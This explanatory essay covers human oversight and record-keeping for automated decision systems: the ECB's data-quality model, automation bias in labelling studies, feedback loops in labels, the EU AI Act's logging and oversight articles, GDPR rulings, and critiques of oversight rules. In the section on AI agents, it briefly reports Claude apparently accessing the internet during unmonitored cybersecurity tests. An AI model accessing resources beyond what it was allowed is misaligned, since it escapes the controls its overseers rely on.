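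Data quality managers at the national central banks look for errors. Fixed rules raise an "exception" when, for example, a value passes a threshold. A manager then confirms the value or corrects it in a tool called iDQM. A second tool lets managers change many records at once, whether or not a rule has flagged them. Both tools create an audit record of the data before and after each change.

Suppose a bond's amount outstanding jumps from €50 million to €50 billion because a provider added three zeros. A manager changes it back, and the audit record stores both figures. A model can use the entry as an example of a record that needed correcting.

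The researchers extracted over 1 million changes covering 25 types of exception. They gave the model features such as the percentage change since the previous month and the change from the median of the last three months. They replaced dates with the time between two events to keep the model from memorising particular days. They trained on the oldest 60% of the data, validated on the next 20% and tested on the newest 20%, because a working system also has to classify records newer than its training data. CatBoost clearly performed best of the four methods they tried. It builds many small decision trees, each of which reduces the errors left by the earlier ones.

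The system had to estimate the probability that a manager would need to change a record, rank the doubtful records, and propose the field most likely to be wrong. It based the ranking on the estimated probability multiplied by the amount outstanding or the company's market value. A €2 billion bond with a 2% chance of an error scores 40 million, while a €20 million bond with a 90% chance scores 18 million. Managers would therefore see the large bond first, although its record is probably correct. This ranking makes sense for statistics that add up amounts, but it leaves errors in small securities near the bottom of the list.

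### Results on two kinds of correction

Most of the million changes came from the bulk tool, but managers would see the model's suggestions in iDQM. The researchers therefore tested the model on all recent corrections and again on a "gold standard" of corrections made in iDQM. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that a manager had changed, and recall is the share of changed records that the model flagged.

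The last column scores the ranking of the first 100 records in the iDQM test. A corrected record in position *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, so one in first place adds 1 and one in third place adds 0.5. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Type of exception | Precision, all corrections | Recall, all corrections | Precision, iDQM only | Recall, iDQM only | Ranking score, iDQM only |
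|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount outstanding | 40.9% | 76.2% | 50.2% | 23.0% | 0.78 |
| Coupon date | 6.3% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Security status | 45.6% | 80.1% | 45.5% | 74.6% | 0.91 |
| Maturity date | 40.9% | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Issue date | 96.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Dividend amount | 36.9% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 62.1% | 0.00 |
| Instrument classification | 73.5% | 99.6% | 24.9% | 36.5% | 0.00 |

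The other 18 types of exception did not appear in the iDQM test, and many were too rare to train a model on. For issue dates, 96% of the model's flags were right in the full test, but it flagged nothing in the iDQM test. Mougan and colleagues conclude that the two tools handle different kinds of error and that lessons from one transfer poorly to the other. Without the iDQM test, the ECB could have installed the model because of its high score on issue dates, even though it gave managers no help with them.

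The ranking scores did not always match the flags. For coupon dates, the model flagged nothing in the iDQM test but still ranked the corrected records almost perfectly, because the ranking uses the probability whether or not it crosses the threshold for a flag. For dividends, the model flagged 62% of the corrected records, but none of them ranked in the top 1,000. Multiplying by market value may have lowered their rank, if most of those corrections concerned small companies.

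### Explanations and the manager's decision

The system can show a manager how much each feature raised or lowered the estimated probability of an error. In an earlier paper, *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) note that experts without technical training may need "an explanation of an explanation". The team also trained a simpler decision tree to imitate the model. The tree was easier to follow but slightly less accurate, with a precision of 74% compared with the model's 81%.

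A third kind of explanation gives the smallest realistic change to the record that would alter the prediction. For one record, changing the security's status code from 100 to 201 would have cleared the flag. The researchers set the method to avoid unrealistic changes, such as moving the issue date to before the company existed. A manager still has to treat the proposed changes with care, because a value that the model classifies as normal can be wrong.

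In the 2022 paper's design, the model sets priorities and managers decide what to change, so the records they open have a human in the loop. But managers can open only a small fraction of the 7 million records. For most of the others, the selection algorithm's choice of value is in effect fully automated. An ECB guideline published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still makes the central banks responsible for the quality of the individual records. The paper itself does not compare levels of supervision or discuss full automation.

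The earlier paper recommends running a new model alongside the existing checks so that experts can test it before they rely on it. It also describes a process for handling errors that the model missed. Users of the data who find such an error tell the data quality managers, who pass it to the production team. The team then looks for similar training examples to work out why the model missed it.

It is unclear whether the CSDB model ever entered routine use. In 2022 the researchers said they had found its limits before moving a full system into production, and that most types of exception had too short a history of corrections. *Careful embrace* (Moufakkir, 2023), an ECB overview of its AI projects, mentions a model that classifies companies and other legal entities but not the CSDB model. *Artificial intelligence* (Cipollone, 2024), a speech by a member of the ECB's Executive Board, confirms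 that the bank uses machine learning to find and prioritise anomalies in its data but does not name the CSDB.

### What a past correction proves

An audit record shows that someone changed a value, but the old value may have been right, or the new one may also be wrong. In another ECB project, which looks for suspicious figures in banks' supervisory reports, staff contacted several of the banks concerned, and some confirmed that they had misreported. A bank's answer about its own accounts is stronger evidence than an edit by someone who had only the database to consult.

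Because of bulk edits, the log contains fewer separate judgements than entries. If a manager decides that 20,000 funds belong in a different class, the log gains 20,000 entries, and if the manager is wrong, the model trains on the same mistake 20,000 times. Bulk edits may also explain why the model caught 99.6% of the changes in instrument classification, since a model trained on the first half of a mass reclassification can easily predict the second half.

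Unchanged records are no more reliable as examples, because a manager may have confirmed them or nobody may have opened them. The log leaves out errors that nobody looked for, as with cancers in women whom radiologists did not recall. The true precision could therefore be higher than the table shows, and the true recall lower.

### How a wrong suggestion becomes a training label

The CSDB model learned from edits that managers made without its advice. Once managers start using the model, new log entries will partly reflect its suggestions. Cipollone warned of a similar problem with language models, which could become "self-referential" as AI produces more of the text they learn from.

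How fast this happens depends on how often people accept wrong suggestions. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, measured this with 18 people they call clinicians, although 14 were still in medical school. Participants marked the medical terms in hospital notes and matched each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Researchers use such labels to train software that reads medical records.

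In the first stage, participants chose the terms themselves. Some then saw ten recommended concepts, and others had to search. Recommendations halved the median time per term, from six seconds to three, and people usually searched further when the right concept was missing. They were less alert to unexpected software failures. When the researchers removed the right concept from some lists where it would normally have appeared, participants labelled only 53% of those terms correctly, compared with 76% for the other groups.

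In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled many terms. They accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions. When the software had marked a real term but given it the wrong label, the median participant accepted that label 17% of the time, and one participant accepted it 58% of the time. That participant had been more accurate than average in the first stage, so accepting wrong labels had little to do with skill. Warnings that a label was low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

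These rates show what would happen if the accepted labels became a test set. Let *e* be the model's error rate and *a* the share of its wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. Assume that reviewers accept every correct suggestion and properly fix the other wrong ones. A share *ea* of the stored labels is then wrong. The current model agrees with the stored labels in 1 − *e*(1 − *a*) of cases, and a flawless model would agree in only 1 − *ea*. With an error rate of 10%, the results are:

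| Wrong suggestions that reviewers accept | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Measured accuracy of the current model | Measured accuracy of a flawless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90.0% | 100% |
| 17% | 17 | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| 58% | 58 | 95.8% | 94.2% |

Once reviewers accept more than half of the wrong suggestions, the flawed model scores higher than the flawless one, so an organisation that compared the two on its own records would keep the worse model.

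Few teams would accept errors at that rate overall, but they may accept particular errors that often. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested the concept "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. At most 15 participants received suggestions, and ten of them accepted this one. Training a new model on their labels would teach it a mistake that most of the experts had endorsed.

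Participants with suggestions also marked fewer of the terms that the software had missed, a median of 58% compared with 74% for those without. Their results fell by an average of 12 percentage points from the first stage, while the other group's rose by four. The participants with suggestions did not notice their decline, and all of them said that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to mark.

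For a database, these omissions may matter more than accepting wrong suggestions. Suppose a model fails to flag 400 wrong records. At the rates in this experiment, managers would find 296 of them working without the model and 232 working with it. The 168 that managers missed when working with the model would enter the next training set as records that needed no correction, so the new model would learn not to flag similar errors.

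Levy and colleagues did not retrain a model on these labels, so they did not observe the loop. Participants who received suggestions also labelled slightly more terms correctly overall, so a hospital that wants to use the labels directly could reasonably accept the trade-off. The trade-off is worse if the labels will train the next model, because the terms that people stopped adding are the most important ones for that model to learn.

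### When old labels decide whether the AI helps

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much an evaluation of an AI can depend on the labels used to test it. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public repository whose labels had also been used to train the AI, and the AI agreed with those labels on 35 of the 50 images.

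The AI raised the students' accuracy, as measured against the repository's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. They judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

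The AI's apparent benefit came mostly from the 23 ambiguous images. Measured against the repository's labels, students' accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on those images and 2.5 points on the rest when they saw the AI's answer. On the ambiguous images, the AI was steering students towards the repository's answer even though the panel could not agree on one.

The repository and the AI both classed two images as healthy, but the panel found arthritis in them. Students agreed with the AI 51 times on these images, and under the repository's labels, all of these mistaken agreements counted as sensible reliance on a correct AI. On three other images, the AI found arthritis that the repository had missed, so 101 agreements with the AI counted as over-reliance.

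The study does not show that the AI had copied the repository's errors. Where the panel disagreed with the repository, the AI matched the repository on 61% of images, compared with 82% of the other images. The panel was not clearly right either, since its members' agreement on exact grades was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the ambiguous images also reduced the AI's benefit more than changing the labels did. The safest conclusion is that whether the AI appeared to help depended on which of two sets of expert labels was used, so a company that tests its model only against the labels that trained it may overstate the benefit.

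### Keeping some labels independent

The simplest remedy is to store where each label came from. Levy and colleagues' software records whether a person created a label or the system suggested it. The CSDB's audit record could show whether a manager found the error alone, a fixed rule flagged it or the model suggested it. It could also show which version of the model was running. Developers could then give accepted suggestions less weight in training and leave them out of tests.

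Marking the origin does not recover errors that people missed because they had the model's help. To find those, people who have not seen the model's output need to label some of the cases. Levy and colleagues propose hiding the suggestions during a first round and having a second person add anything missing afterwards. Another option is to record each person's answer before showing the AI's, as in the knee study. In that study, the students' first answers were as accurate as their answers in the session without AI (60.4% in both, by the repository's labels), so such answers may provide independent labels with little extra work.

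CSDB managers could check a random sample of securities against the issuers' own documents, without seeing the model's scores. The sample has to include records that the model did not flag. As with Utah's planned monthly checks, a small sample would contain few errors, so managers could sample more heavily where errors are common, if the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling. Developers should keep these records out of training so that they can test each new version fairly.

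Planted errors can measure how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions. If reviewers accept 17% of the planted errors and the model appears to be wrong 8.3% of the time, its true error rate is about 0.083 / (1 − 0.17) = 10%. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The acceptance rate can also be used in training methods that allow for a known share of wrong labels.

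These precautions are easiest to take before a log exists. *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time series outlier detection* (Fajt Mayer, Quaratino and Cordero Romero, 2024) describes an ECB model that looks for unusual figures in the balance sheets of about 2,850 banks. The model learned what normal data looks like without labels, because nobody had run outlier detection on this data before. The paper proposes sending a limited number of flagged figures to the national central banks and collecting their feedback. If the ECB later trains a model on that feedback alone, it will have labels only for figures that the first model flagged. Adding some randomly chosen figures to each batch, without identifying them, would show what the first model had missed.

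## European rules on human oversight and automatic records

Michigan, Allegheny County and the ECB each chose what to store about their decisions. The EU's AI Act will require companies to design "high-risk" systems that keep logs automatically and that people can oversee. In July 2026, shortly before these rules were due to take effect, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. A 2023 court ruling extended that restriction to some credit scores.

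### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, software that sorts job applicants' CVs, and exam scoring. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety laws, including medical devices, so it probably covers breast-screening software.

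The Act might not cover a program like MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment software. The Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output, and MiDAS followed rules that the agency had written. The GDPR, however, restricts automated decisions whatever the technology.

### Automatic logs

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the text of the logging rule, which requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system presents a risk, notice substantial changes to it, and monitor it once it is in use.

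For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log must contain. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance on complying with the Act, also notes this and suggests using logs to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift. A provider that logged only the time and score of each prediction could do neither well, but it is unclear from Article 12 alone whether such a log would be enough.

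The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a watch list. For these systems, the log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The log need not keep the image if the system fails to recognise someone on the list, so an auditor could count false matches but not missed ones. Breast screening has a similar gap for women whom radiologists do not recall.

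Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (for providers) and the European Commission's *Article 26* (for deployers). They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The Future of Life Institute notes that banks and other financial institutions that provide such systems keep the logs with the documents financial law already requires.

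Keeping logs for six months would have been too short for most of the errors in Michigan, Allegheny County and breast screening. Michigan began its large reviews more than two years after MiDAS went live, and a screening programme can take just as long to learn that it missed a cancer. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose the AI's scores before it learned which women had cancer. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so the hospital should arguably keep its logs for longer, but it has to work out how long for itself.

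### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rule as it stood after the July 2026 changes. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any case, and stop the system safely. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

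Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not generally require a human in the loop, so a deployer could let predictions take effect and have staff monitor them if the risk were low enough. The article could apply to a radiologist who reads every image and to an employee who watches a dashboard.

Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest, because awareness does not always prevent it. Medical students still followed many faulty prescribing alerts after researchers had warned them about such alerts. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require anyone to measure that share. A deployer could train its staff about automation bias and give them an override button without finding out whether they notice wrong predictions.

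The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one person. The gain is smaller if both make the same mistakes, for example because they see the same blurred photograph. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

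The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In its view, an organisational chart is not enough to prove this, and a deployer should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom they contact when something goes wrong.

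### The new dates and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the regulation, the main reasons for the delay were late technical standards and countries that had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

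Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring product in 2029 that lacks the required logs, if the vendor first sold it in early 2027. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding existing products, but it also gives them a reason not to change old designs.

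The amendments also let the European Commission limit the Act's requirements, including those on logging and oversight, for Annex I products where another product-safety law offers at least the same protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. The EU also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support it.

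Harmonised standards would tell companies in practical terms how to comply, and a system that meets one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Companies now designing logs or override screens therefore have the general wording of Articles 12 and 14 but no harmonised standard for either.

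### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, lists three exceptions: the person has consented, the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or a law expressly allows it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

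A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan, and the bank then decides whether to lend. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

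Barot describes the ruling as a finding that bank employees' involvement was not meaningful because they always followed the score. The Court's test is slightly different and depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, whether or not an employee signs the letter. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The ruling also helps applicants in practice. The bank often doesn't know how the agency calculated a score, so a right that applied only against the bank would be of little use to them.

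The ruling narrows the difference between a prediction and a decision. A fraud score of 85% remains a prediction if a clerk weighs it against other evidence, but it is in effect a decision if the clerk blocks every payment that scores above 80%.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives broader advice in TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and oversee it effectively. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. It would apply to a hotline or a hospital where staff officially decide everything but rarely depart from the score.

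A log of overrides could help establish how strongly people rely on a score. Suppose a bank's staff approve three of 1,000 applicants who score below the agency's cut-off. The staff may be relying heavily on the score, or they may have assessed the applicants carefully and found that nearly all of them really were bad risks. To tell which, the bank would need to know what else the staff looked at and how they respond when a score is wrong.

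### What a usable decision record contains

Article 12 does not specify what most logs must contain, so an organisation has to work out what it would need to investigate a wrong decision. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes one design. The model answers yes, no or "to be decided", and the undecided cases can go to a person. Each record contains an input identifier, the model and its version, the probability of each answer, the threshold, and the final answer after the system applies the threshold. An auditor can then reconstruct both what the model calculated and the rule that turned the result into an action.

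If a record stores only an identifier that points to a changing database, a later lookup may not return the input the model received. In Allegheny County, looking up a family again returned the true history, and only the stored scores and inputs showed that the tool had used zeros instead. A usable record needs a copy of the inputs as the model received them, or a link to a version that nobody can alter.

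Chandrasekaran's record also ends before anyone reviews the case. To study human supervision, the organisation has to add what the person saw, what they did and how the case turned out. For the customer from Leeds who bought a camera in Lisbon, a full record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Country: Portugal; amount: €640; usual country: UK | Whether the model had the right facts |
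| Model version | 4.2 | Whether an update changed the scores |
| Score | 85% | Whether scores match how often fraud occurs |
| Threshold in force | Block above 80% | Why the system recommended a block |
| What the clerk saw | "High risk", without the customer's note about a trip | Whether the clerk could have noticed the error |
| Who acted, and when | Clerk 17, six seconds after opening the case | Whether anyone had time to review it |
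| Action | Confirmed the block | Whether the clerk followed the system |
| Later outcome | Customer confirmed the purchase the next day | Whether the prediction was wrong |

The entry on what the clerk saw is easy to leave out because it describes the screen rather than the model. Without it, an auditor who finds the customer's note in the bank's files might conclude that the clerk ignored the note, when in this example the clerk never saw it.

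Time stamps can reveal approvals that nobody could have considered properly. In Michigan, time stamps and the word "batch" showed that software had closed cases which an agency witness attributed to an examiner. Time stamps are weaker evidence of how carefully a person reviewed a case they did open, because six seconds may be enough to recognize an obvious fraud, and a clerk can leave a case on the screen for ten minutes without reading it.

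The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, then using the patterns to improve monitoring, training and the model. The records would be more useful if staff gave a short reason for each override. "Customer had told us about the trip" suggests the model lacked an input, whereas "score seems too high" doesn't identify the problem. Asking for reasons only when staff disagree with the model would discourage overrides, so the bank could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree.

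### How records reveal errors

Replay means running the stored inputs through the stored version of the model again. The result should match the score staff saw. If it doesn't, the organisation can look for the fault by comparing the score staff saw, the replayed score, and the score the model gives for inputs taken afresh from the original source.

If the score on the screen differs from the replayed one, the fault probably lies in the software that ran the model or displayed the result. If those two match but the score from fresh inputs differs, the model probably received bad data, as happened with the false zeros in Allegheny County. The fresh score can also differ because the family's circumstances have changed since the decision, so the auditor should use source data from the day of the decision where it exists.

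An organisation can also use replay to test a new threshold. Suppose that last month a bank blocked 120 payments with scores between 80% and 90%, and 18 of them turned out to be genuine. A threshold of 90% would have let those 18 payments through, but also the 102 fraudulent ones. The bank can make this comparison only if it stored the outcomes as well as the scores.

Complete records also let auditors draw a random sample from all cases, including those nobody reviewed. To estimate an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, they need roughly 1,100 cases:

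*n* = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,118.

With 200 cases, the margin would be about 2.4 points, nearly as large as the error rate. If the records show which cases a person reviewed, auditors can take a separate sample from the unreviewed cases, where errors are most likely to have gone undetected.

Drift checks need no human judgement about individual cases, so they can run every day. Suppose 40% of the families in the data used to build a hotline's model had no earlier child-welfare case. At 80 calls a day, the hotline makes 560 decisions a week, and random variation would usually move the weekly figure by no more than about four percentage points. If a broken query then returned zero earlier cases for half of the families who had them, the figure would jump to 70%. A simple alert on that one input would reveal the fault within a week, even if staff noticed nothing odd about the scores.

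A fault would not stand out this way if it affected few cases, or if it changed the meaning of a field without changing how often each value occurs. For example, if a clinic swapped two patients' test results, the overall distribution of results would stay the same.

### What a record cannot reveal

A replay can match perfectly and still reproduce a wrong prediction. MiDAS would have calculated the same averaged wages every time, because the mistake was in the agency's method. Only a source outside the system, such as a payslip, would have revealed the mistake. Chandrasekaran likewise notes that auditable records allow people to review a system's behaviour but do not guarantee that the system is right.

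The outcome field also has gaps, because a lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An organisation should leave unknown outcomes blank. If it enters "correct refusal" because nobody complained, a later model may be trained on that guess.

A low override rate does not show that staff were free to disagree. The *TechDispatch* report describes an algorithm that Poland's employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A log would have recorded that an adviser accepted the classification, but not the manager's instruction.

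### Privacy and storage

A good decision record also duplicates sensitive information. For a child-welfare hotline, the record could include arrests, mental-health treatment and earlier reports about a family, all visible to everyone with access to the log. The record also tracks employees. If managers use the time stamps to set targets, staff may review cases faster or leave them open longer, which would make the times less informative.

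The GDPR requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep and how long they keep it. This conflicts with the need to keep records for years until an outcome is known. An organisation could separate names from the records, restrict access, and delete free text earlier than scores. It could also keep full inputs only for a random sample. That would be enough to audit the error rate, but it would not help someone outside the sample who discovers three years later that the system wrongly accused them of fraud. That seems a good reason to keep the whole record for decisions that can take away someone's income or child.

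This conflict is sharper when auditors check for discrimination, because they may need to know people's ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendments let providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, must not pass it to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

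Storing records is often cheap. At 5 kilobytes per record, a hotline making 80 decisions a day would need about 150 megabytes a year. Images take far more space. At 100 megabytes per examination, copying the mammograms of 106,000 women would take more than 10 terabytes, though a hospital that already archives the originals could store a fixed link to each one instead. Paying people to examine the records will probably cost more than storing them.

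### AI agents that act

These records suit a system that makes predictions, but an AI agent can also act by itself, for instance by filling in a form on a website. A log of the model's outputs could contain every word the agent wrote in the form without showing that it had sent the form to a real organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's output from the agent's decision and its action, and proposes a record that links all three to the source data and the eventual effect. For the form, the record would need to include the website's address, the agent's permission to use it, the text it submitted and the site's reply. Even then, someone has to read the record in time. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests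 and found some in which Claude may have accessed the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its public models. Agents therefore also need controls that work before they act, such as a person's approval for messages to outside organisations.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

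Some critics think requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt. An agency that would hesitate to let unreliable software cut people's benefits may go ahead if an employee has to approve each cut. When the employee misses the errors, the agency and the software company can blame the employee.

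An experiment by Green and a colleague supports the first part of this argument. As Barot describes it, participants saw an algorithm's risk score beside each defendant's description and estimated the risk that the defendant would commit another crime. They did worse than the algorithm alone, could not judge how well they or the algorithm had performed, and amplified its bias against some groups. Experiments with physicians and AI have produced similar failures, though in some tasks people improve on the AI's results.

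The *TechDispatch* report, from a data protection authority, warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful decisions, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. Barot's review adds that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because people may blindly accept its suggestions or reject them on principle.

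Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the system. This would move much of the responsibility from the employee who uses the software to the institution that chose it.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so an override button does not excuse an inaccurate model. This answers part of the criticism but not Green's point about evidence, because a provider can satisfy the wording of Article 14 without showing that overseers catch errors.

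Gaube and colleagues want to improve the design of oversight rather than abandon it, and they propose at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another watches for patterns across many cases and can have the model retrained, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is more demanding than requiring a named reviewer.

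The American cases give both sides some support. Pressure from outside the agency corrected Michigan's averaged wages, and objections from professional boards took a risky heart medicine off Utah's list. Those two cases support the institutional oversight that Green favours. But public approval before launch would probably not have caught Allegheny County's false zeros, and hotline staff prevented some of the harm there.

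The European standards bodies have not finished their standards for high-risk systems, so they could still act on Green's demand for evidence. They could ask providers to test, before a system goes on sale, how many planted errors overseers catch and how many correct predictions they overturn. Deployers could repeat the test with their own staff, since a reviewer with 300 cases a day may perform very differently from one in a vendor's trial.
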